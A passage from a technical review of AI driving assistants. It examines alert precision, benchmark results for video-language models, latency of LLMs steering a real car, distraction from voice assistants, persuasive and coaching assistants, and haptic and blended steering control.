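That comparison is rough, because a system that always alerts doesn't rank anything and many of the videos are short. But every system tested had an *M* between 0.50 and 0.53, including some that were barely better than chance at telling dangerous seconds from safe ones. So a high DAUS is weak evidence that a system stays quiet when it should.

### What a precision of 0.188 means for a driver

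Of every 16 seconds in which VLAlert signals danger, about 3 come shortly before an event and 13 do not. The system merges neighbouring seconds and drops isolated ones, so the ratio of false to true alerts that a driver hears would be different. Some of the 13 are also early warnings of real events, since an alert six seconds before a crash counts as a mistake.

The other published scores show how often the system signals danger when it shouldn't. One of them, F1, is 0.297 and combines precision with the share of danger seconds that the system catches, *r*. Solving for *r* gives:

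r = F1 × P / (2P − F1) = 0.297 × 0.188 / (0.376 − 0.297) ≈ 0.71

VLAlert's balanced accuracy, 0.648, is the average of *r* (0.71) and the share of other seconds in which it correctly doesn't signal danger. That share must be 2 × 0.648 − 0.71, or about 0.59. VLAlert therefore signals danger in about 71% of the seconds when it should and 41% of the seconds when it shouldn't.

If the 41% false-alarm rate held on ordinary roads, the system would signal danger for about 25 minutes of every hour. Ordinary driving is probably calmer than these videos, two-thirds of which contain an event, so the rate might well be lower. But events would also be much rarer. If there were one hazard every 1,000 minutes, as in the opening calculation, with five seconds of danger before each, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.006% for even half of the seconds with alerts to be correct.

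VLAlert's developers could raise its threshold, but it would then miss more events. They could also use its danger estimate for something less intrusive than a warning, such as choosing which clips a fleet's safety manager should look at.

### Takeovers as a test of danger

Wang and colleagues also tested VLAlert on 221 clips from real cars with partial automation. In each clip, the car drives itself under supervision for ten seconds before the driver takes over. Two reviewers selected the clips from an initial 285, removing takeovers made mainly for reasons other than safety, such as comfort. The takeover is an independent sign that the driver saw danger, unlike a label added afterwards.

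VLAlert issued an alert in the last five seconds before 88.7% of the takeovers, on average 3.9 seconds ahead. Open-BADAS did so before 74.2%. Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite, a small general model not specifically trained for the task, did so before fewer than 4%.

Every clip contains a takeover, however, so a system that alerted constantly would have scored 100%. VLAlert's false-alarm rate makes this a practical concern. If it signalled danger at random in 41% of seconds, it would do so at least once in 93% of five-second periods (1 − 0.59⁵). False alarms cluster and the system suppresses isolated ones, so the real figure should be lower than 93%. To measure it, the researchers would need clips from the same cars at times when the driver had no reason to take over.

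A second difficulty is that these drivers noticed the danger and acted on it, so an alert would have told most of them something they were about to work out for themselves. A warning is most useful to a driver who has stopped watching, but that driver doesn't take over, so the researchers have no takeover to collect. Although the clips can show that VLAlert often agrees with attentive drivers, they can't show that it would rescue an inattentive one.

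### Models that stay silent and models that won't stop

Some video models are specially trained to decide when to speak without a prompt, but the best ready-made system for continuous video scored only 17.9% on DriveStreamBench. One of these systems, Dispider, repeated every second that the event would happen in zero to five seconds. Another, VideoLLM-online, tended to acknowledge the instruction at the start of the clip, which counted as an alert, and then fall silent.

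Cui, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *From Perception to Prediction and Intervention*, found the opposite fault in a test of 12 models. One of their tasks uses dashcam videos of accidents and asks the model to warn before the collision. Each video has a marked period in which a warning is due. MMDuet2, a model trained to choose between speaking and silence, gave no warning in any of these periods. JoyAI-VL-Interaction, another model of this type, missed 79% of them. (The paper's text swaps the two figures, but its chart and scores agree on this order.)

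A miss in this count can be a warning that came too early. The study scores each model twice, once giving early warnings no credit and once giving them partial credit. JoyAI-VL-Interaction's score rises from 19.7 to 50.6 out of 100 with partial credit, so many of its misses were early warnings. MMDuet2 scores zero both ways, but it alerted in time in 43.4% of the sudden-appearance cases in DriveStreamBench. Its silence in this study may therefore be due as much to how the test phrased the request as to any inability to see danger.

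General models more often replied too many times. Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a small one, replied three or more times in 53 of the 100 accident periods. The study divides the score by the number of replies, since a driver needs only one warning. Without that penalty, the model would have scored 71.4 instead of 21.3. Cui and colleagues suggest that the specialised models replied too rarely because their training included far more moments of silence than moments with a reply.

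OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Luna scored highest of the 12 on this task, at 74.6, but missed 37% of the periods. The researchers trained Qwen3-VL-4B with a small set of new examples, including 600 accident warnings, and raised its score from 41.8 to 87.6. Without credit for early warnings, the trained model scored only 32.9, so most of its warnings evidently came before the marked period. A driver could welcome such early warnings when the danger is real but find false alarms irritating.

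The accident task cannot distinguish between those two cases, because it seems to include no uneventful drives. In the study's other tasks, some videos call for no reply, and a silent model gets credit for them. MMDuet2 got no credit for staying silent on the accident task. The scoring also penalizes mistimed warnings only lightly. A warning two seconds from the ideal moment keeps 90% of its value, and one five seconds away keeps 78%.

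Showing the models more frames per second did not help either. When the rate doubled from one to two frames per second, JoyAI-VL-Interaction's accident score fell from 50.6 to 38.8, and that of the untrained Qwen3-VL-4B fell from 41.8 to 30.0. In DriveStreamBench, the same change hardly affected the alerting scores but nearly doubled the computing time.

### A car that keeps moving while the model thinks

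These benchmarks use recorded video that pauses until the model answers, but real traffic keeps moving. *DrivingBench* (Ramabadran, Mahns and Gessler, 2026) had general-purpose models drive a real car and measured the delay between seeing the road and responding to it. The models were steering, not warning a driver, but an assistant that gave warnings would face the same delay.

The researchers fitted a 2022 Toyota Corolla with a device that let a model request camera images and set the steering and speed. The car had to follow a 127 m course between cones in a car park at little more than walking pace. A person sat behind the wheel with a foot over the brake. If a command was still running, the car kept moving while the model generated the next one. Each model had up to three attempts.

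| Model | Median time before a motion command | Distance covered in that time at 120 km/h | Best result on the course |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 4.9 s | 163 m | Finished |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 5.4 s | 180 m | 6% |
| Grok 4.6 | 12.5 s | 417 m | 11% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 22.2 s | 740 m | 45% |

The times run from the model's previous request, such as one for a camera image, to its next motion command. Only GPT-6 Astra finished the course, on its second attempt, and it took nearly five minutes to drive what a person could drive in well under a minute. In the example at 120 km/h, where the stopped car came into view 150 m ahead, even the fastest of these models would have responded after the crash.

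A warning would take less time than the table suggests. The models in the table were working out how far to turn the wheel and for how long, and they exchanged messages with the car through an agent program and a phone connection. A warning needs only one word, and VLAlert's small model produces its answer in 0.18 seconds. But a smaller model may judge a scene less well, as the smaller Qwen3-VL models did on DriveStreamBench. Developers will have to measure how much worse the judgements get when they use a small model or switch off a large one's reasoning. None of these studies compared the same model's alerts with and without reasoning.

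Delay also means that a model acts on an old picture. The car typically moved about 4 m between taking the last image GPT-6 Astra had seen and accepting the model's command. On its best attempt, Claude Fable 5.1 ordered a gentle right turn 20 seconds after its last image of the course. The turn was too gentle, and the safety driver had to brake in front of a planted island. A stale warning could also mislead a human driver. A driver who hears "cyclist on the right" after passing the cyclist may look in the wrong place.

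GPT-5.6 Sol was almost as quick as GPT-6 Astra but never got past the first corner, so speed was not the only obstacle. Eight of the eleven attempts ended at that corner. The models detected the cones but placed the lane on the wrong side of a line of cones. GPT-5.6 Sol, for instance, treated a cone's colour as marking the side of the lane. After failing, the models often described their mistakes accurately and then repeated them. Each model had only one session, so the ranking could easily change with more trials.

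Ramabadran and colleagues changed their system because of the delay. In an early version, the model planned a path for the car to follow, which was meant to hide the delay. In one test the car rolled 2.4 m while the model was planning, and the software rejected a valid turn because the car was no longer where the path began. The final version gives the model the age of every image. A warning system could use the same information to drop alerts based on images that are too old. This would spare the driver some confusing messages, but the driver would get no warning of a real hazard if the model responded too slowly.

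## Assistants that talk: experiments on attention, persuasion and learning

A driver can listen to a spoken message without looking away from the road, which is why carmakers have moved phone calls, messages and radio controls from screens to voice commands. But listening, understanding and working out a reply all take attention that driving also needs. A driver in the middle of a conversation may react late to brake lights even while looking at them. Benchmarks of alert timing can't measure this effect because nobody is driving during the tests.

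### What a conversation costs

The *detection response task* is one way to measure how much talking distracts a driver. A small red light at the edge of the driver's view comes on every three to five seconds, and the driver presses a switch worn on the thumb when they notice it. Drivers whose minds are busy press later or miss the light. If talking added 0.3 seconds to the reaction time in the earlier example of a driver approaching a stopped car at 120 km/h, the driver would use up 10 of the 21 spare metres.

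Strayer, Cooper and colleagues used this task on residential streets in Salt Lake City for *Talking to your car can drive you to distraction* (2016). They tested 257 people aged 21 to 70 in ten 2015 car models, each with its own voice system for making calls and, in most cars, tuning the radio. On their scale, driving with nothing else to do scores 1. Driving while checking sums and memorising words, a deliberately hard task called OSPAN, scores 5. The voice systems averaged 3.34 and ranged from 2.37 to 4.57. Participants then took the cars home to practise for five days, but commands that were difficult on the first day were still relatively difficult on the last. Older drivers found the systems more demanding than younger ones did, and the mental load lingered after a driver finished a command.

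Earlier experiments by the same group suggest what causes the mental load. Listening to the radio or an audiobook was not very distracting. Phone calls and listening to messages each scored about 2. Dictating replies scored about 3, even though the researchers had rigged the system never to mishear. Apple's Siri, which made mistakes and forced drivers to start again, scored above 4, and two drivers crashed in the simulator while using it. Whether the voice was human or synthetic made no systematic difference. Composing a reply was therefore demanding in itself, and dealing with errors added to the load. Language models should reduce the load from errors because they don't depend on exact phrasing, but drivers still have to think of what to say.

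The closest modern equivalent of this work supports that expectation. *Visual and Cognitive Demands of a Large Language Model-Powered In-vehicle Conversational Agent* (Monk, Ayala and colleagues, 2026) reports on 32 people who talked to Google's Gemini Live while driving on public roads. Two of its five authors work for Google and the others for Exponent, a consulting firm. Single questions and longer conversations both produced about as much load as a hands-free phone call, which was less than OSPAN but more than following directions on a screen. The load did not grow as a conversation went on. Glances away from the road averaged well under the two-second limit for a single glance in NHTSA's guidelines.

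These results look much better than Siri's, but the two studies used different tasks and baselines. Strayer and colleagues compared each voice system with driving alone. Monk and colleagues used on-screen directions as their low-load condition, so their comparison doesn't show how much load Gemini Live adds to driving alone. NHTSA once planned separate guidelines for voice systems but has not published any.

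### Does talking cause crashes?

Monk and colleagues treat hands-free calls as a low-risk benchmark. They cite several large studies that recorded everyday driving and found no increase in crashes or near-crashes during conversation. But *Talking-associated cognitive loads degrade the quality of gaze behavior* cites evidence that using a phone makes a crash four times as likely, and that hands-free phones are no safer than hand-held ones.

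Laboratory studies consistently find that talking slows drivers' reactions, yet the crash risk from talking in everyday driving is low. Monk and colleagues suggest that drivers compensate by slowing down, leaving more room or pausing the conversation when the road gets difficult. If they are right, hands-free calls are a poor guide to the risk of an assistant that starts conversations itself, because the driver no longer chooses when to talk.

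An assistant that can see the road might learn to stop talking at difficult moments, as a considerate passenger does. In a 2008 simulator study by Frank Drews and colleagues, drivers made fewer errors when talking to a passenger than on a hands-free phone, and the passengers held back when driving became demanding. But a 2018 review of many experiments, which Monk and colleagues cite, found that passengers and phones impaired driving about equally, so passengers who can see the traffic evidently don't always stop talking.

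### A chatbot and steadier driving

One experiment found that a talking assistant made driving smoother. In *ChatGPT on the Road*, Bond, Choe and colleagues (2025) put 40 people (average age 24) in a moving simulator at Virginia Tech. Each person made three drives of about 15 minutes, in varying order, one with no assistant, one with a scripted voice, and one with CARA, a ChatGPT-based assistant they could talk to whenever they liked. Each drive had four alarming events, such as a child running into the road or a driver honking from behind.

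After each event, both assistants made the same sympathetic remark, which a hidden operator played. The main difference was that drivers could have a conversation with CARA. The table shows how much three aspects of the driving varied, as standard deviations.

| Variation in | No assistant | Scripted voice | CARA | CARA compared with no assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speeding up and braking | 4.30 | 4.13 | 3.66 | −15% |
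| Sideways acceleration | 0.97 | 0.87 | 0.76 | −22% |
| Position in the lane | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.21 | −16% |

All three differences are statistically significant, and so are those between CARA and the scripted voice. Bond and colleagues had expected conversation to distract people. They suggest that drivers chose easy moments to talk. Conversation may also have relieved boredom, since the route had no turns. In an earlier experiment they cite, people who had been driving for well over an hour kept to their lane better when given something to talk about.

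Steadier driving is not always safer, however. A driver who brakes hard for a child drives less steadily than one who barely reacts. Bond and colleagues did not report how quickly people responded to the events, how many collisions they had or where they were looking. Their results could reflect either calmer drivers who anticipated trouble or preoccupied drivers who responded less.

Drivers asked CARA about the road even though it could not see it. In 19 cases they wanted driving guidance, such as whether they could overtake the vehicle ahead. CARA did not adequately handle about 35% of all requests, partly because of connection problems and misheard speech. Newer assistants can use a camera, which would help them answer some questions about the road but also give drivers more reason to rely on the answers.

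### Persuading drivers to put the phone down

An assistant could also try to change what the driver is doing. In *Driver Assistant*, Xiang, Li and colleagues (2025) built one at Zhejiang University for Level 3 cars, in which the driver may do other things but must be ready to take over. GPT-4 received a text description of the traffic, weather and light, and a record of the driver's distractions based on data from eye-tracking glasses. It decided whether to speak and wrote a friendly suggestion, while a cartoon face on the screen looked happy or anxious.

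The researchers first checked whether GPT-4 stepped in when experienced drivers thought it should. The model and three drivers each judged 30 scenarios, and the researchers measured agreement with *kappa*, which is 0 for agreement no better than chance and 1 for perfect agreement. The model agreed reasonably well with each driver (0.66 to 0.72), but less than the drivers agreed with one another (0.79 to 0.87). GPT-4 had also written the scenarios, so real roads might be harder to judge.

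The researchers recruited 40 people for the main experiment and analysed results from 36, whose average age was 26. Participants rode in a simulated car for 20 minutes with the persuasive assistant and 20 minutes with fixed spoken messages, such as "Raining outside", that did not depend on what the driver was doing. During each ride they could read posts on a phone, type a message, reach for something on the back seat or drink water. The researchers counted how often they did these things in each five-minute section.

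| Section | Fixed messages | Persuasive assistant | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| No risk: clear weather, light traffic | 6.31 | 4.51 | −29% |
| Low risk: rain, slippery road | 5.46 | 3.66 | −33% |
| Medium risk: roadworks, single lane | 5.20 | 3.80 | −27% |
| High risk: evening, heavy traffic | 1.66 | 3.11 | +87% |

Over the whole ride, people did 19% fewer side tasks with the persuasive assistant than with the fixed messages, but in the most dangerous section they did nearly twice as many. Between the safest section and the most dangerous one, drivers cut back on side tasks by 74% with the fixed messages but by only 31% with the persuasive assistant. Xiang and colleagues describe this more even pattern as a balanced allocation of attention, but a driver should pay much more attention in heavy evening traffic than on an empty road.

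The experiment can't show what caused the reversal. Drivers may have relied on the assistant to judge the risk. The assistant's tone may also have been too gentle. The researchers had interviewed 20 drivers about how they wanted to be persuaded, and based on the answers told the model to be casual and avoid dwelling on bad consequences. The order of the rides could also have affected the results, because the paper lists the fixed messages first and doesn't report whether the order varied.

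Xiang and colleagues also interpret smaller changes in pupil size as a sign of lower mental load. This is weak evidence, because pupils respond to light as well as effort, and the sections differed in brightness. The study reports no takeover times, so it can't show whether a driver who had put the phone down was any better prepared to drive.

### A racing coach that explains itself

A spoken assistant could teach people to drive well enough that they no longer need its advice. *Improving Human-Autonomous Vehicle Interaction in Complex Systems* (Kaufman, 2025), a dissertation at the University of California San Diego, tests this with a racing coach. The 41 participants had held driving licences for at least five years but were new to racing. They drove a simulated version of Thunderhill Raceway in California, watched the coach drive four laps, and then drove again.

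The coach was a program trained by trial and error to drive the track. Kaufman based its explanations on those of four human instructors. The main lesson was the *racing line*, the path through the bends that lets a car go fastest. "What" explanations told the learner where the car should go, such as the left edge of the track. "Why" explanations gave the reason, for example that a wider arc preserves speed. The four groups received different combinations, and learners who got any instruction had about eight minutes of it.

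| Group | People | Distance from the racing line | Speed | Mental load after watching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 10 | Got worse | Comparison group | 13.1 |
| Spoken "what" | 10 | 0.3 m better than comparison group | Smaller gains than comparison group | 14.0 |
| Spoken "what" and "why" | 11 | No significant difference | No significant difference | 14.2 |
| Line shown on the track, spoken "why" | 10 | 0.3 m better than comparison group | No significant difference | 11.9 |

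Learners who heard only where to go kept closer to the line, but their top speed rose by 9 mph (14 km/h) less than the comparison group's. They may have concentrated on position and neglected everything else. Learners who saw the line on the track and heard the reasons improved their position without this shortfall in speed. Those who received the same kinds of information entirely through speech described it as "overwhelming". Mental-load scores from a standard questionnaire followed the same pattern, but the differences between groups were not statistically significant.

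Kaufman attributes the results to how well the information suited speech. A learner who hears "move to the left edge" has to work out exactly where that is, whereas a line on the track shows it. Reasons are easier to say than to draw. This hypothesis is sensible for road assistants too, but the evidence is thin. Comparing three groups with a fourth on four measures of driving makes 12 tests, and at the usual 5% threshold about 0.6 of them would come out significant by chance, on average.

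Averaged across all the groups, including the one without explanations, lap times fell by about 14 seconds and top speed rose by almost 6 mph (9 km/h). Because everyone watched the coach before driving the second time, the effect of coaching can't be separated from that of practice, which could account for much of the improvement.

Trust in the coach also rose in every group, with no significant difference between groups. People who had received no explanation, and whose position on the track got worse, came to trust the coach about as much as those it had taught. Across the whole sample, the third who trusted the coach most improved their position more than the third who trusted it least, but it is unclear whether trust helped them learn or resulted from their learning.

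The learners heard the explanations while the car drove itself, so the experiment provides little evidence about advice given to someone who is driving. Separating the explanations from the driving could be an advantage, but a car with partial automation cannot safely do this on the road because the driver still has to supervise. It would be better to give the explanations in a simulator lesson or a talk after the drive.

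### Choosing the moment

Timing matters more when the assistant starts the conversation. *ProVoice* (Susak, Liu and colleagues, 2026) cites a road study that collected 2,734 reactions from drivers to being interrupted. Drivers were less willing to talk just before complicated manoeuvres, such as entering a roundabout, than when driving straight in light traffic.

ProVoice kept the timing of the assistant's message fixed and varied how the assistant delivered it. Nineteen people, seven of whom had only provisional licences, drove a virtual car towards a parking place while the assistant suggested a different one. After each drive they rated the assistant for mental demand, predictability and usefulness. A program used the ratings to choose the next version, a method called Bayesian optimisation. The program adjusted the volume of the alert, the glow of the dashboard, the visibility of a symbol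 and how much the assistant did without asking. Each person completed 28 drives, in two sets.

The assistant seemed less demanding, more predictable and more useful over the drives. But participants drove the same route each time, which would make almost any assistant seem easier to deal with. Susak and colleagues acknowledge that they ran no control trials in which the program chose settings at random. When the program could adjust the assistant's independence, the best-rated versions averaged close to a setting in which the assistant acts unless the driver objects. One participant thought asking for approval could be dangerous because the driver has to stop and answer. But a driver busy with traffic may not object in time to a change of route.

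Hamid, Li and Liang (2026) varied the timing in *When 2Talk*, but their 41 participants were front-seat passengers in a simulated, fully automated car, wearing virtual-reality headsets. One version of the assistant announced every event immediately. The other followed fixed rules written by the researchers. It spoke at once, waited 20 seconds or said nothing, depending on the importance of the event and whether the passenger was watching the road or using a phone.

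| Average rating out of 7 | Always speaks | Speaks selectively |
|---|---|---|
| Appropriateness | 4.50 | 5.09 |
| Interruption | 3.71 | 2.14 |
| Usefulness | 4.51 | 3.71 |
| Trust in the decision | 4.95 | 4.96 |

The selective assistant interrupted people less but was also less useful, because it did not mention some events. Delaying a message, such as one about a later arrival time, made it less intrusive without significantly reducing its usefulness. When an emergency vehicle appeared, both versions gave the same message at the same moment, yet passengers rated the selective one as slightly more interrupting (2.46 against 1.90). Ratings can therefore differ by about half a point even when the assistant does the same thing at that moment.

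Passengers interpreted silence differently. Some didn't want to hear about things they could see through the windscreen. Others wanted a message because, as one put it, it "confirms that the car noticed the event too". People who already trusted automated cars were much more favourable to the selective assistant, so a single rule will not suit everyone.

These findings apply only indirectly to human drivers. When a pedestrian crossed, the selective assistant kept quiet because the passenger was watching the road and the car was already giving way, so no harm would follow if the passenger missed her. A driver who missed her could kill her, so before staying silent, an assistant for drivers would need good evidence that the driver had seen her. Only unimportant messages can be delayed, because a car at 120 km/h travels 667 m in 20 seconds.

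### Liking an assistant and driving safely

Participants in Xiang and colleagues' experiment rated the persuasive assistant as more useful than the fixed messages and better at managing distraction. They were also more willing to use it, even though they had done more side tasks while using it in the most dangerous section. In Bond and colleagues' experiment, 25 of 39 people liked CARA best despite its many failures. Participants rated it as more competent than the scripted voice (5.03 against 4.29) and had more emotional trust in it (3.77 against 2.63), but their cognitive trust, measured with separate questions, did not differ significantly (4.82 against 4.64).

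Some research measures only whether people like what an assistant says. *Vision-Language Assistant for Emotional Reactions to Risky Driving* (Choi, Lee and Tu, 2026) describes the "Keep Yelling Assistant", which spots cars cutting in and complains about them on the driver's behalf. In a survey, 108 people chose a tone, from neutral to furious, and rated the replies. The best combination of models scored 4.29 out of 5. Nobody drove with the assistant, so the score can't show whether its shouting calms an angry driver or makes matters worse.

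Whether drivers like an assistant still affects safety, because they switch off assistants that annoy them. But an enjoyable assistant can also increase risk if it leads people to talk more. Suppose the risk of a crash doubles while a driver is talking. A driver who talks for 10% of the time then has a total risk 10% higher than one who never talks. If a more entertaining assistant raises the share to 30%, total risk is 30% higher, even though each minute of conversation is no more distracting. Monk and colleagues' comparison with phone calls covers the load of a conversation, but not how many conversations people will have.

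### What a road trial would have to measure

Small simulator studies can expose a bad design before anyone uses it on the road, as the side-task counts at Zhejiang did. They can also detect large, immediate effects, especially when each person tries every version. They can't establish that an assistant prevents crashes, and their participants don't represent the driving public well. The average ages in the Virginia Tech and Zhejiang experiments were 24 and 26, whereas Strayer and colleagues found the heaviest load among older drivers. None of CARA's participants had used ChatGPT's voice feature while driving, so some of their enthusiasm may have come from novelty.

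A road trial that counted crashes would have to be enormous. For two equal groups, the standard approximation is:

crashes needed = 4 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / (ln R)²

*R* is the crash rate with the assistant divided by the rate without it. The other numbers set a 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting a real effect. To detect a 20% reduction (*R* = 0.8), the trial would need about 630 crashes. If an ordinary driver crashes once in 40 years, the trial would have to follow 28,000 drivers for a year. Detecting a 10% reduction would take more than four times as many.

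A smaller trial could use video to count near-crashes and measure how quickly drivers brake, how much room they leave and where they look. Each driver's assistant could spend several weeks in each of three settings, in random order: silent, speaking only when asked, and speaking unprompted. Comparing the settings within the same driver would keep the results from being skewed by careful people choosing different technology. The researchers would also need to record how long people talk and in what traffic, and keep measuring for a few minutes after each conversation, since the mental load can outlast it.

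Drivers' responses to hazards that the assistant fails to mention would be the hardest thing to measure. A driver who has heard a warning about every pedestrian for three months may start to treat silence as a sign that the road is clear. Researchers can't safely stage such failures in traffic, so they would have to find them in the recordings or test the same drivers on a closed track at the start and end of the trial.

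## Steering together: experiments with blended control

With blended control, the driver and the system both steer, whereas a talking assistant leaves the steering to the driver. Engineers combine the two inputs either at the steering wheel, where the driver can feel the system's contribution, or in software.

### At the wheel or in software

In *haptic shared control*, the car always goes where the steering wheel points, but a motor pulls the wheel towards the system's target angle, usually like a spring:

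guidance torque = K × (system's target angle − actual angle)

*K* is the stiffness of the spring. If it is very high, the system is effectively driving, and if it is zero, the driver steers alone. At values in between, drivers can yield by relaxing their arms or resist by tensing them. A cap on the torque ensures that the driver can override the system. *Modeling and analysis of driver behavior under shared control* (2020) describes a simulator with a cap of 5 newton metres, which a driver could always overpower.

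In *mixed-input* control, software reads the driver's command and blends it with its own:

u = αu_human + (1 − α)u_machine

Here *u* is the command sent to the car and α is the driver's share, from 0 to 1. With blending, the car may go straight while the driver steers left. Abbink, Mulder and Boer (2011), in *Haptic shared control*, object that drivers can't easily tell what the system contributes, so they don't know when or how to disagree with it. Drivers may also lose their feel for how the car responds.

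The two methods have similar mathematics. If the driver's arms also act like a spring, with stiffness *K_h*, and we ignore the pull of the tyres, the wheel settles where the two torques cancel:

angle = (K_h × driver's target + K × system's target) / (K_h + K)

This is the blending formula with α = K_h / (K_h + K), except that the driver can raise α at any moment by tensing up and can feel when the assistant is steering differently.

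### When the average hits the obstacle

Suppose a 2 m wide crate lies in the road and a 1.8 m wide car is heading for the middle of it. To miss the crate, the car's centre has to pass at least 1.9 m to one side of the crate's centre. The driver steers to pass 2.5 m to the left (−2.5) and the machine steers to pass 2.5 m to the right (+2.5), and either plan would work.

| Driver's share, α | Blended path | Result |
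|---|---|---|
| 1 | −2.5 m | Passes on the left |
| 0.8 | 0.8 × (−2.5) + 0.2 × 2.5 = −1.5 m | Hits the crate |
| 0.5 | 0 m | Hits the middle of the crate |
| 0.2 | +1.5 m | Hits the crate |
| 0 | +2.5 m | Passes on the right |

The car hits the crate at any α between 0.12 and 0.88. With α at 0.5, the driver could compensate by aiming 7.5 m to the left, which would bring the blended path back to 2.5 m left. But if the machine then switched to the left as well, the path would jump to 5 m left, twice as far as either of them intended.

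Averaging is harmless when the driver and the assistant are both steering to pass on the same side. If one aims 2 m to the left and the other 3 m, the car passes at 2.5 m. *Model-based Evaluation of Driver Control Workloads in Haptic-based Driver Assistance Systems* (2022) makes the same distinction, simulating conflicts over which manoeuvre to make separately from conflicts over the path to take.

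A haptic wheel doesn't remove the problem, because the driver's arms would have to be about seven times as stiff as the motor's spring to reach an α of 0.88. Abbink and colleagues describe a design that avoids this by letting the driver choose which way to steer. When an obstacle appears, the motor reduces the wheel's stiffness around the straight-ahead position, or makes it negative, so that steering away becomes easier in both directions. Once the driver chooses a side, the motor helps steer that way. In a simulator, drivers with this system crashed less and used less force than drivers without assistance. They also responded at least 0.1 seconds sooner, and a car at 120 km/h travels 3.3 m in 0.1 seconds.

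### Better lane keeping and fights over the wheel

Haptic guidance reliably helps people stay in their lane. Abbink and colleagues cite a 2005 experiment by Paul Griffiths and Brent Gillespie in which it improved lane following by at least 30% and reduced the need to look at the road by about 29%. But when obstacles forced drivers to change lanes, the drivers hit more obstacles with the guidance than without it, because the motor kept pulling them back into their original lane. The Delft group later built a version that switches to the new lane when the driver pushes hard enough. The switch feels like pushing the car over a small hill, and using the indicator makes the hill less steep.

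In *Sharing control with haptics*, Mulder, Abbink and Boer (2012) found that drivers with guidance strayed less from the lane centre than either drivers without it or the guidance system with nobody holding the wheel. This supports the idea that a driver and a guidance system can steer better together than either can alone. However, the guidance was deliberately gentle, which made it weak when it steered alone. A system designed to steer by itself could have kept to the lane better.

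A later Delft experiment also measured the drawbacks. Thirty-two people drove a simulated single-lane road at a fixed 100 km/h, pressing a button whenever a red square appeared. Towards the end of each drive, the guidance shut down without warning 1.5 seconds before a bend.

| Measure | No guidance | Guidance | Guidance at double strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average distance from lane centre | 0.23 m | 0.16 m | 0.14 m |
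| Self-reported workload, out of 100 | 35 | 28 | 24 |
| Reaction time to the red square | 0.62 s | 0.61 s | 0.62 s |
| Driver's average torque on the wheel | 0.64 N·m | 0.85 N·m | 0.93 N·m |
| Furthest from lane centre in an earlier, identical bend | 0.44 m | 0.34 m | 0.27 m |
| Furthest from lane centre in the bend after the shutdown | 0.46 m | 0.56 m | 0.68 m |

People felt they were working less, but on average they applied more torque. They also did not notice the red squares any sooner, so the guidance may not have freed much attention. When the guidance was twice as strong, their responses varied widely, with some resisting the motor and others almost letting go of the wheel.

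After the shutdown, people who had been driving with the strong guidance strayed about 50% further than they had without any, but they soon recovered. The researchers judged the danger modest because the drivers still came no closer than 3.7 seconds to crossing the lane edge, on average, compared with 2.5 seconds during ordinary unguided driving. But the 2.5 seconds is the worst moment in about six and a half minutes of driving. In the same bend, the figure without guidance was 5.2 seconds.

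Guidance that acted only when the car was heading more than half a metre off centre left no measurable aftereffect. It was less precise but prevented large errors just as well. Designers worried about dependence could therefore make guidance less frequent, with some loss of accuracy and, in this experiment, driver satisfaction.

Losing full automation at such a moment can be worse. In a 2008 simulator experiment by Frank Flemisch and colleagues, a sensor failed without alerting the driver just before a bend. Drivers with shared control stayed on the road, while all those with automated steering ran off it. This result is the main evidence behind Abbink's preference for shared control, although a complete failure at the start of a bend is about the worst case for automation.

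Steering guidance can also lead people to drive faster. In *Does haptic steering guidance instigate speeding?*, Melman, de Winter and Abbink (2017) found that drivers averaged 113 km/h with guidance and 106 km/h without it, a difference that adds about 15% to the energy in a crash. Reducing the guidance torque above a set speed prevented the increase.

The right strength of steering guidance seems to depend on the driver's state. In *Effect of Adaptive and Fixed Shared Steering Control on Distracted Driver Behavior* (2021), 18 people made double lane changes in a simulator while sensors on their forearms measured muscle activity. Guidance that adjusted its strength to this signal reduced workload and the risk of leaving the lane more than fixed guidance did, whether or not the driver was distracted. In a University of Leeds thesis, Maggi concludes that steering help is extremely beneficial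 after the system hands over control, when the driver is less engaged, but that after a driver chooses to take over, the same help may cause the driver and the system to steer against each other.

### Teaching by handing back one control

Guidance can keep a learner on course without teaching them to steer. In *Shared Autonomy for Proximal Teaching*, Srivastava, Iranmanesh and colleagues (2025) used mixed-input control to teach racing on a simulated version of Thunderhill, the track used for the spoken coach. Their system, Z-COACH, first identifies which skill a learner is ready to improve, drawing on the *zone of proximal development*, psychologist Lev Vygotsky's term for what a learner can do with help but not yet alone.

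Each learner drives some laps alone and some with the machine supplying 80% of the steering, braking and throttle (α = 0.2). The system divides the track into segments and scores how closely each lap follows an expert's. It then calculates a value for each skill:

value of a skill = sum over segments of (relevance of the skill × improvement with help)

Suppose a learner's score improves with help by 5 points in a bend, where steering has a relevance of 0.8 and throttle 0.2, and by 1 point on a straight, where steering has a relevance of 0.1 and throttle 0.9. The value of practising steering is 0.8 × 5 + 0.1 × 1 = 4.1, and the value of practising throttle is 0.2 × 5 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.9, so the learner practises steering. A skill that stays poor even with help gets a low value, because the learner may not be ready for it.

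During practice, the learner has full control of the chosen skill while the machine still supplies 80% of the control for the other two. This avoids an old objection to physical guidance, that people who are moved through an action may not learn to do it themselves.

The study had 50 participants, none of whom had driven on a racetrack. A professional coach watched videos of the first 20 and ranked the skills each should work on. The system's rankings matched the coach's with more than 90% accuracy for those who had received strong help, but only ten people had. The researchers randomly assigned the other 30 to five minutes of practice, either alone or with Z-COACH. Everyone then drove three laps without help.

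| Average change from first laps to final laps | Practised alone | Practised with Z-COACH |
|---|---|---|
| Lap time, for completed laps | −11 s | −29 s |
| Times the car crossed a lane line or left the track | −3.4 | −33.5 |
| Jerk (lower is smoother) | +2.1 | −6.6 |
| Laps finished within three minutes | +7 points | +28 points |

The first three differences between the groups are statistically significant, but the last is not. So drivers improved once support ended, by more than practice alone would explain. This is better evidence of teaching than the spoken-coach experiment produced.

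But the final laps came straight after the practice, so they can't show whether the improvement lasted a week. The experiment also can't show whether choosing the right skill mattered. Learners with Z-COACH were told what to practise and had help with everything else, and either could have been enough to produce the improvement. A third group practising a randomly chosen skill would have separated these effects from the effect of choosing the right one.

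Learners found the practice mode more challenging than the strong help, but no less helpful. One said it was difficult and didn't feel useful at the time, but thought their steering had improved afterwards. A carmaker that judged such systems by immediate satisfaction might therefore reject one that teaches well.

### Inferring what the driver intends

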